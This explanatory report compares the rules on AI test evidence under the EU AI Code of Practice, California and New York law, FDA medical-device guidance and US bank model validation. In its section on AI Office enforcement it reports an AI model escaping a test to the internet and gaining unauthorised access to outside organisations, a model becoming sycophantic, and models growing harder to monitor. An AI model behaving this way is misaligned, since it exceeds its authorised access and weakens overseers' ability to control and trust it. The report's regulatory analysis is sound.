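Under Appendix 3, a testing team also needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. Signs of this expertise under the Code include holding a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or having worked in the field for three years. The team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering help to find bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

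The team needs time as well. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Because this is only an example, a company that allowed eight days could argue that its tests were simple or that it had run them before. Even so, an official can use the figure to question a shorter period. If a Model Report shows that testers received the final model on a Monday and the company released it the following Friday, the company should have to explain how the testers did the work in that time.

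These standards apply to the full risk assessment that a company must complete before release and again when certain changes occur. The lighter evaluations it can run during development do not have to meet them.

### Outside evaluators

A signatory normally has to bring in independent evaluators in addition to its own team and give them adequate access, time and information. It must not store or analyse their test inputs or the model's answers without permission. This stops the signatory from learning which questions the evaluators asked and training the model to do well on them.

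Under Measure 7.4, the company must attach any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It must also explain why it chose them. The evaluators control the publication of their findings, but their independence in practice also depends on other factors.

There are two exceptions. One is for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible in principle, but there is no figure for how much extra caution the uncertainty calls for.

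The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company already understands well.

### The exemption for similar models

Developers often release a cheaper or faster version of an existing model. Repeating every test on it could waste time that testers might better spend on a new and more dangerous one. Appendix 2 therefore lets a company compare the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The new model qualifies for a given risk if:

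- the company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that harm
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks (quick standard tests) of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error
- the company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially

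The company may ignore a minor gain in ability if it doesn't materially increase the risk. It must leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, and justify the comparison in the Model Report. It then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates either. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model.

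The quick benchmark is the weak point. Suppose a new model gets the same score as its predecessor on 200 questions about computer security, but its developer has trained it to work on its own for hours without losing track of a task. It may be a much better hacker, but short questions would not reveal this. The third condition should catch the change if the developer recognises its importance, but not if nobody has noticed it.

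A reference model usually must have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. But a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even though no one had to send the AI Office a Model Report on it, if the company knows it well and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This apparent loophole should matter less every month, because a model that scores no higher than one from early 2025 is unlikely to be among the most dangerous on the market in 2027.

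If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. It may keep selling the newer model in the meantime, unless the discovery also shows that the newer model's risks are unacceptable.

### Delivery and updates

A company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It doesn't have to wait for a response or approval, so the model may already have millions of users when an official first reads the report.

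Measure 7.7 also lets a company delay the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must send an interim report straight away, with its reasons for release and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results and samples from Measure 7.3, so the AI Office could wait up to three weeks for the evidence behind the company's argument that the model is safe.

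When the full report arrives, the company can redact passages only where national security law justifies it, not to protect trade secrets. This is an advantage over published documents, whose readers can't tell whether a number was left out because publishing it would be dangerous or because it would embarrass the company.

Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. This can happen when a condition the company listed under Measure 7.2 comes true, when the model gains new tools, or when a similar model, including another company's, is involved in a serious incident or near miss. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change.

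This rule would not catch every silent change. When GPT-4o became unusually agreeable, OpenAI could have argued that flattery did not affect whether the model could help with a cyberattack, and so did not undermine the case for release. A regulator could have replied that the Code lists large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk, but that argument would not have been easy to make.

A company must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model has not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why.

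Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but they need not gather this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it. An official who asks in 2034 why a company accepted a risk in 2026 may therefore get an account that staff compiled from old emails after receiving the request.

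### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to dozens of companies in August 2026, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in information that a provider would leave out of its own report.

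The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could also restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic are the first serious test of these powers. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model reached the internet during a test in the summer of 2026 and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing a Euronews article, that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked leading developers, among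 other things, whether they run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the two companies in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

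Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that described the Hugging Face break-in as legally unclear for the same reason. However, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg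 that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Signatories of the Code accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and the Code lists sealed test environments among its security measures. But a voluntary code can't expand what the Act covers. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory. It is much harder to defend when the experiment results in a break-in to another company's computers, though a court may decide that the text doesn't allow that distinction. If the companies' lawyers are right, the AI Office can read about a dangerous test in the Model Report when the model goes on sale, but may have no power over how the company ran the test.

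Some critics think the Office relies too much on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing use. The Office's handling of the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered lends some support to this argument. It could tell that the documents were insufficient, but it responded by asking the same companies for more.

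### California and New York

California's SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, relies more on publication than EU law does. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of those risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

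The public therefore has a firmer right to a summary in California than under the Code, but the state government gets much less information than the AI Office. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 doesn't require them to send transcripts, scoring rules or a full set of results.

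The reports on internal use cover activity that may fall under the EU's research exemption. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a model's hack of another company may not qualify if no one is hurt.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of the text with wording close to that of California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

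California and New York both punish false statements. In California, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request risks the same fine as for other breaches. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

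The EU's wording is also broader, because an incomplete answer can be an offence even if every sentence in it is true. A California developer that published only the two sentences on the imaginary system card would probably not have made a false statement. The attorney general could argue that the summary was misleading or had too little detail, but would first have to learn what the company had left out. SB 53 gives the state no routine access to the test results.

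## Submitting test evidence for an AI medical device

In the United States, most manufacturers of AI medical devices must submit their test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait for its decision before they can sell a device. FDA reviewers can ask for more evidence or turn the device down. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 don't give officials the power to require approval before a new chatbot is released.

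Suppose a manufacturer has built an app that examines a photo of a mole and tells a family doctor whether to refer the patient to a skin specialist. The app is a medical device because it helps diagnose disease. What the manufacturer has to send the FDA depends on how risky the app is and whether a similar device is already on sale.

### Three routes to market

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the three main routes. The 510(k) is named after a section of the law, and the older device that the manufacturer compares its own with is called the predicate.

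| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate risk, with a predicate on sale | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate in use, technology and performance |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | The device is reasonably safe and effective under the general rules and any special ones the FDA sets for its type |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence supports the device's safety and effectiveness |

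None of the routes requires a fixed number of patients or a particular type of study. Manufacturers using the 510(k) route have often relied on accuracy tests with stored patient records, while premarket approval requires clinical evidence about the device itself.

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already on sale, called the predicate. If the mole app finds about as many melanomas as a predicate app, it may qualify, even if nobody has shown that patients do better with either. The predicate does not have to use AI, as long as the new device raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

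As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Existing guidance mostly suits models like the mole app, which give one of a few fixed answers.

### A draft that is still a draft

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft issued on 7 January 2025, gives the fullest account of what a submission should contain. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its second-priority list. The guidance was still not final on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027.

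The guidance will not be binding even when it is final. "Should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. But the draft draws on the FDA's experience of reviewing AI devices, so a manufacturer that departs from it will probably have to explain why.

### Keeping the test separate from the training

The FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the people who develop the model. The test data should generally come from different clinics than the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate.

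Separate clinics matter because a model can learn the habits of a clinic instead of the signs of a disease. In one of the FDA's examples, which fits the mole app well, doctors tend to lay a ruler beside a melanoma before photographing it, so a model may learn to look for rulers. Test photos from the same clinic would also contain rulers, so the model would get an excellent score. Photos from a clinic that doesn't use rulers would expose the mistake.

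The testers also need a trustworthy way to decide which moles were cancerous. The draft calls this the reference standard, the best available version of the truth. For a mole that a surgeon removed, the reference standard would be the laboratory's finding. Most harmless moles are never removed, so the manufacturer would probably have to rely on specialists' opinions for those. It should then report how many specialists there were, their qualifications, how often they disagreed, and how it kept them from seeing the app's answers.

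As under the AI Act, the manufacturer should fix its success criteria before the test. The FDA goes further by asking for a justified sample size and a complete analysis plan, and it generally does not accept a score without an estimate of how much it could vary by chance. The manufacturer should explain any repeated test and any difference between the version it tested and the version it will sell. It can also discuss its plan with the FDA before the test, so that an outside body sees the criteria before there are results. The AI Act doesn't require an outside body to see the criteria that early.

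Excluding bad photos can also distort the score. The FDA gives the example of two skin apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photos as low quality. That app may look more accurate because it has excluded the difficult cases. Suppose our manufacturer tests its app on photos of 200 melanomas. The app rejects 30 and finds 153 of the other 170, which gives a sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) of 90%. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the app rejected, and recalculating as if it had got all of them wrong. The sensitivity is then 153 out of 200, or 76.5%.

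### Patients, phones and doctors

An average can hide a group of patients for whom a device works badly, so the draft calls for results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and by clinic, type of disease and equipment, including the brand of camera.

If a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group, it needs enough patients from that group to support a firm statistical conclusion. Otherwise the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers", which it does not define. The looser standard is understandable, since reaching a firm conclusion about every combination of age, skin tone and phone would take an enormous study. But it lets a manufacturer avoid the larger sample by making no claim about the patients it knows least about.

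The FDA also wants to know how much a device's answer varies when the patient's condition has not changed. In a repeatability test, the same doctor might photograph one mole ten times with the same phone. If the app recommends a referral for six of the ten photos, its advice depends partly on which photo the doctor happens to take, and a test with one photo per mole would not show this. A reproducibility test would use different doctors and phones.

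Doctors could also misunderstand or ignore good advice from the app, or stop looking carefully once it has said that a mole is harmless. For AI that helps doctors interpret medical images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. The draft also covers usability testing, which checks whether people can find, understand and apply the information they need. According to the draft, a display meant to explain the model's reasoning, such as coloured patches on the photo, can seriously mislead users if the manufacturer hasn't tested it properly.

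The FDA recognises that testing before sale can't control every risk, because patients, equipment and medical practice change. It recommends a monitoring plan that looks for falling performance and its possible causes. For a 510(k), the most common route, it generally does not require such a plan unless the rules for that type of device call for one, so it may never see one. It can require monitoring as a special control in a De Novo decision or as a condition of premarket approval.

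All manufacturers still have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. These reports might not reveal a slow decline in the mole app's performance, because a doctor who misses one melanoma has no obvious reason to blame the software.

### The example model card

The FDA's draft includes a completed model card, though the agency does not require one. The card appears in a public summary of a fictional product that screens adults for "Disease X" using a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

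The fictional manufacturer tested the software on the records of 25,000 patients from five health systems. Sensitivity was 84%, and 55% of the people it flagged had the disease. The summary also gives these results as patient counts. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have Disease X, the software finds 168 and wrongly flags 136 people without it. These counts are far more useful to a doctor than the percentages. The card also warns that only 10% of patients in the studies were under 40, so the software's performance in younger people is less certain.

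Even so, the example appears to contain a mistake. To show equivalence, the summary compares the new device's sensitivity of 87% with its predicate's 82%. But the 87% comes from data the manufacturer used while developing the model. Sensitivity in the separate test was 84%, which reduces the new device's lead from five percentage points to two. The summary also doesn't state that both devices analysed the same patients, although the draft elsewhere calls this key to a fair comparison.

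The results by race also need care. Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the sample, or about 75 people. If Disease X is as common among them as in the whole sample, only about 15 have it. The summary reports a sensitivity of 83.6% for this group, but a single missed case changes that figure by almost seven points. The FDA left the margins of error blank because the data are fictional. A real summary should include them, and it would help to give the number of patients with the disease in each group.

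### Approval for changes that have not happened yet

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than an AI model developers may want to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

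The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance, unlike the draft guidance on AI devices. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates it to 18 August 2025. The guidance replaced a December 2024 version. Predetermined change control plans are optional.

A plan begins with a list of changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that these should be specific, limited in number and possible to verify. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every user will get the same update. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of a skin-lesion tool may use the plan to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to add heat imaging or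 offer the tool directly to patients.

The second part is the test protocol. For each change, the manufacturer describes:

- how it will collect new data and keep the test data separate
- which parts of the model it may retrain, and what would trigger retraining
- how it will test the new version, including the acceptance criteria
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the results

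Under the December 2024 text, the manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Without the comparison with the original, performance could fall by one point with each update and nobody would notice the total decline. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the FDA expects it to record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is fair when a faulty file ruined the test, but a manufacturer under pressure could also use this exception to explain away a bad result.

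The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, including the risk of bias. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar on the December 2024 version, explains that the assessment should also show how the planned tests reduce those risks. Two changes that are harmless separately could cause trouble together, for example if the mole app accepted photos from cheaper phones and also lowered its standard for rejecting blurry pictures.

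A manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan will usually need a new submission, and Brown and Szewczyk warn that it may be breaking device law. If it follows the plan, it keeps the test results in its own records, and the FDA doesn't have to see them before the update reaches patients. In the December 2024 text, the FDA says it does not intend to re-review the adequacy of such changes when the manufacturer later applies for something else. Reviewers therefore have to find any weakness in the tests when they read the plan, possibly years before anyone runs them.

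### A retrained app that passes on average

The mole app's manufacturer has an authorised plan that allows it to retrain the app on new photos. The retrained version must meet three acceptance criteria. Its overall sensitivity must be at least 88% after allowing for chance. It must not raise more false alarms than the original. Its sensitivity must not fall by more than five percentage points for patients with lighter skin or for those with darker skin.

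The manufacturer retrains the model and tests both versions on the same photos of 1,000 melanomas, which its developers have never seen:

| Patients | Melanomas | Found by the original | Found by the retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 810 (90%) | 846 (94%) |
| Darker skin | 100 | 88 (88%) | 76 (76%) |
| All | 1,000 | 898 (89.8%) | 922 (92.2%) |

False alarms have not increased, and the new version comfortably meets the overall criterion, missing 78 melanomas instead of 102. But among patients with darker skin, it misses 24 instead of 12. Sensitivity in this group has fallen by 12 percentage points, so the update fails the third criterion. The manufacturer has to record the failure and keep the original version in use.

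It then looks for the cause and finds that nearly all the new training photos came from clinics with few dark-skinned patients. It can collect more photos and retrain, but it should not keep testing new versions on the same 100 melanomas until one passes. Its developers now know which melanomas the model missed, so they could end up fitting the model to the test. The good overall result does not allow it to relax the third criterion either, because changing an authorised plan generally takes a new submission.

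If the plan had contained only the first two criteria, the manufacturer could have released the update without asking the FDA. A small sample could have had the same effect. With ten melanomas in patients with darker skin instead of 100, a fall of this size would have meant about one more missed cancer, which anyone could have attributed to chance. An FDA reviewer should therefore ask which groups have their own criteria and how many patients with the disease the manufacturer will test in each.

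### How EU device law and the AI Act fit together

In the EU, the mole app would first have to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment normally falls into a class that requires assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation of the evidence that the device is safe and benefits patients, and must continue to collect evidence after the device goes on sale.

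Because the app needs a notified body, it is also high-risk under the AI Act. The manufacturer can prepare one technical file covering both laws, and the notified body checks both sets of requirements in a single assessment. The AI Act adds more detailed duties on training data, logging and human oversight, and it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health. A manufacturer could have good clinical evidence and still lack an adequate account of where its training photos came from.

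Device law requires clinical evidence and, normally, a notified body's certificate before the app can go on sale, even while the AI Act's high-risk duties are postponed until August 2028. Job applicants have much less protection during the same delay.

The arrangement may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would no longer apply to them directly, and the EU would have to bring those requirements in through device law. Supporters can argue that this avoids duplication, but the AI-specific duties would depend on later rules that may be weaker or slow to arrive.

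The AI Act treats pre-determined changes much as the American plans do. If a system continues to learn after sale, pre-determined changes covered by the original assessment don't require a new one. However, the EU publishes less about most devices. Device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so a patient who wanted to know how the mole app did in its tests might find no published results.

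### What the evidence for authorised devices has looked like

The FDA publishes summaries of most of its decisions. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined the summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the manufacturers reported only retrospective studies, which use data that already exist. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which collects data after the study begins. Of the 130 summaries, 93 did not report testing at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned results for demographic groups.

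Wu and colleagues also trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from three US hospitals. The models did worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not been trained on, which supports the FDA's later advice on testing at separate sites.

A larger study suggests that the gaps persisted. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Lin, Jain and colleagues in JAMA Health Forum, covered 691 devices cleared by July 2023. The summaries gave no study design for 46.7% of the devices, no training sample size for 53.3% and no demographic information for 95.5%. Only six devices had results from a randomised trial.

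Both studies describe what the public can read. The FDA receives much more than it publishes, so reviewers may have seen a sample size that is missing from a summary. But a doctor deciding whether to buy the mole app doesn't have the reviewers' file and would have to trust their judgement. All these devices came before the 2025 draft, so the numbers can't show whether its advice on public summaries has helped.

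*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), also in JAMA Health Forum, found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation (testing with patients or their data).

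The study found that missing clinical validation and recalls tend to go together, but this does not show that validation would have prevented the recalls. It may have prevented some, since a test with real patients can expose the kind of measurement error behind many of them. There are other possible reasons for the link, however. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more units, so that more people notice faults, or have larger departments for reporting them. They may also make different kinds of device, such as scanners with many parts that can fail.

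The timing is hard to interpret too. Any recall by November 2024 of a device authorised early that year was necessarily an early one, so the many recent devices in the sample push up the share of early recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect sign of danger. In the United States, a recall can mean a software correction with no injuries, while a device that misses cancers without anyone noticing may never be recalled. The study gives the FDA good reason to look harder at devices without clinical validation, but it can't show how many recalls a validation requirement would prevent.

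### What a randomised trial adds

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how much more a regulator can learn when researchers test a device in actual care. The trial team randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists supported by AI or by two radiologists without AI, the usual practice in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in The Lancet, gives the full results.

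A retrospective test would have taken old scans, run the AI on them and compared its answers with the known diagnoses. This is quick and cheap, and it can show that a model is useless before any patient relies on it. But the AI's answers can't affect what happened to the women scanned, so the test doesn't show whether radiologists would have trusted a correct warning or become careless when the AI flagged nothing. The records may also leave out cancers that nobody found.

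In the trial, radiologists made real decisions with the AI's help, and the researchers then followed the women until their next screening. The women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI, so differences between the two groups of women are unlikely to explain the results. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

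The follow-up also let the researchers count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings. Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Fewer interval cancers would be a better sign that the AI was finding dangerous tumours earlier. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that screening with AI was not much worse by this measure, and weaker evidence that it was better.

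Even a trial of this size leaves a regulator with questions about a particular product. In the United States one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so a comparison with readings by two radiologists in Sweden doesn't directly show what the AI would add there. The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and its full results came out in January 2026. A manufacturer with an authorised change plan could have retrained its model several times in between.

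## Documenting and validating models in banks and insurers

A US bank usually doesn't need its supervisor's approval before it starts using a model to decide who gets a loan. The bank's own staff check the model and write a report, which a government examiner may read months or years later. Banks therefore have more freedom than the manufacturer of the mole app. But a bank also finds out how good its model was, because within a year or two it can see which borrowers have kept up their payments.

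From 2011 to 2026, the main US text on checking such models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. A much shorter text replaced it in April 2026, but the older one explains the work more fully.

The 2011 guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on those estimates. It can arise because the model is wrong or because someone uses a sound model for a purpose it wasn't built for. Model risk management is the set of practices a bank uses to control both problems.

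### Validating a loan model

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates the chance that a customer with a new personal loan will default, or stop repaying, within a year. The bank wants to use the estimates to decide whom to refuse and what interest rate to charge everyone else. Before doing so, it gives the model to a validator who did not help build it.

The validator first checks conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense. The developers should have left evidence for each of their choices, including the data, the variables and the assumptions. They used 50,000 loans made between 2015 and 2019, when unemployment was low, so the validator asks how the model would perform in a recession. She also compares the model with other ways of making the same estimate.

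Then she changes the inputs slightly to see how much the estimate changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. When she lowers one applicant's monthly income from $3,000 to $2,990, the estimated chance of default jumps from 4% to 9%. Ten dollars shouldn't matter that much. The jump happens because the developers sorted incomes into bands and put a boundary at $3,000.

Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank puts the model into use. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also compare the model's estimates with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's score. A close match is only mildly reassuring, since the bureau may have built its score on data from the same few good years.

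Under the guidance, banks should also study overrides, cases where staff overrule the model. Suppose loan officers approve 300 applicants whom the model would have refused. The model put their average default risk at 12%, so about 36 should default, but only nine do. The officers seem to have information that the model lacks, perhaps that seasonal workers who earn little in winter catch up in summer. According to the guidance, overrides that consistently improve on a model are often a sign that it needs rebuilding.

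Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. One form of it is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers didn't use to build the model. The period must also match the forecast, so a model that predicts defaults within 12 months needs 12 months of results. Leaving out the 300 overrides, the bank follows 10,000 loans for a year:

| Estimated chance of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Range allowing for chance | Actual defaults |
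|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 36 to 64 | 55 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 99 to 141 | 150 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 174 to 226 | 290 |
| All | 10,000 | 370 | 334 to 406 | 495 |

For each group, the range comes from

$$np \pm 1.96\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

where $n$ is the number of loans and $p$ is the estimated chance of default. If the estimates were right and each default were independent of the others, the actual number would fall inside the range about 95% of the time.

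Defaults are not independent, because a factory closure or a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once. The true ranges are therefore wider than the ones in the table. Still, under the guidance, the bank should look for an explanation for the 90 more defaults than expected in the riskiest group. The developers may have left something important out of the model, or it may have been a bad year.

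The model still ranks people correctly, since the groups defaulted at rates of 1.1%, 5% and 14.5%, in the order it predicted. The model may be good enough if the bank only wants to turn away its riskiest applicants, but if the bank also uses the estimates to set interest rates, it is charging too little. At a loss of $6,000 per default, the 125 extra defaults cost the bank $750,000.

The table excludes everyone the bank refused, so the back-test would look the same if the model had wrongly rejected 400 reliable people. The overrides are valuable because they are the only cases in which the bank found out what happened to people the model had marked for rejection.

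Some models take too long to back-test. A bank can't wait 30 years to learn whether its mortgage model works, so the guidance suggests early-warning measures in the meantime. For example, the bank could count how many borrowers miss a payment in the first three months.

Under the 2011 text, a bank should review each model at least once a year and validate any material change. When it adjusts a model, it should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new one does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one.

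### What the validation report should say

The 2011 guidance asks for a report that covers which parts of the model the validator reviewed, how the model might fail in different economic conditions, and whether the bank needs to adjust it or add other controls. The report should open with a clear summary of the model's purpose, the results, the main limitations and the key assumptions. For the loan model, the summary might read:

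> This model estimates the chance that a personal-loan customer will default within 12 months. It ranks borrowers in the right order, but defaults were 34% higher than it predicted, and 45% higher in the riskiest group. The developers used only loans from 2015 to 2019, so its performance in a recession is unknown. Estimates jump when monthly income falls below $3,000. The bank may continue to use the model to rank applicants. It should stop using the model to set interest rates until the developers have corrected the estimates and an independent reviewer has checked the correction.

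An executive with no training in statistics could act on this. It also separates a use the evidence supports from one it doesn't, whereas the imaginary chatbot provider's covering letter contained a claim, "safe for the public", inferred directly from a score.

The summary should be backed by enough detail for an outsider to follow. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the covering letter to the guidance, asks for documents that let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, what it assumes and where its limits are. A bank can test this easily by giving the file to a competent employee from another department and asking them to explain the model. The file is incomplete if they need the developer's help.

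### Effective challenge

A good report is useful only if the bank acts on it. The guiding principle of the 2011 text is "effective challenge", meaning critical review by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

Suppose the loan model's validator works for the head of consumer lending, whose bonus depends on how many loans the bank makes. The validator can find the problem at $3,000, but she has good reason to understate it. The bank could improve her incentives by moving her to its risk department, but the head of lending could still ignore her report unless she had the power to delay a launch.

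Under the 2011 guidance, staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict a model's use. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should either not use the model or use it only under very tight constraints until it has fixed them.

The guidance also suggests checking for influence by looking for cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of a validation. This evidence is much harder to fake than an organisation chart. If a bank validated 200 models last year and changed none of them, its validators aren't challenging the developers, unless the developers are exceptionally good.

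### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, issued a new version. Bankers call it SR 26-2, and its text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but it asks for less almost everywhere else:

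| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Without it, managing model risk "will be ineffective" | It "helps to support" managing model risk |
| Readers unfamiliar with the model | Should be able to understand it from the documents | Not mentioned |
| Contents of validation reports | Described | Not described |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
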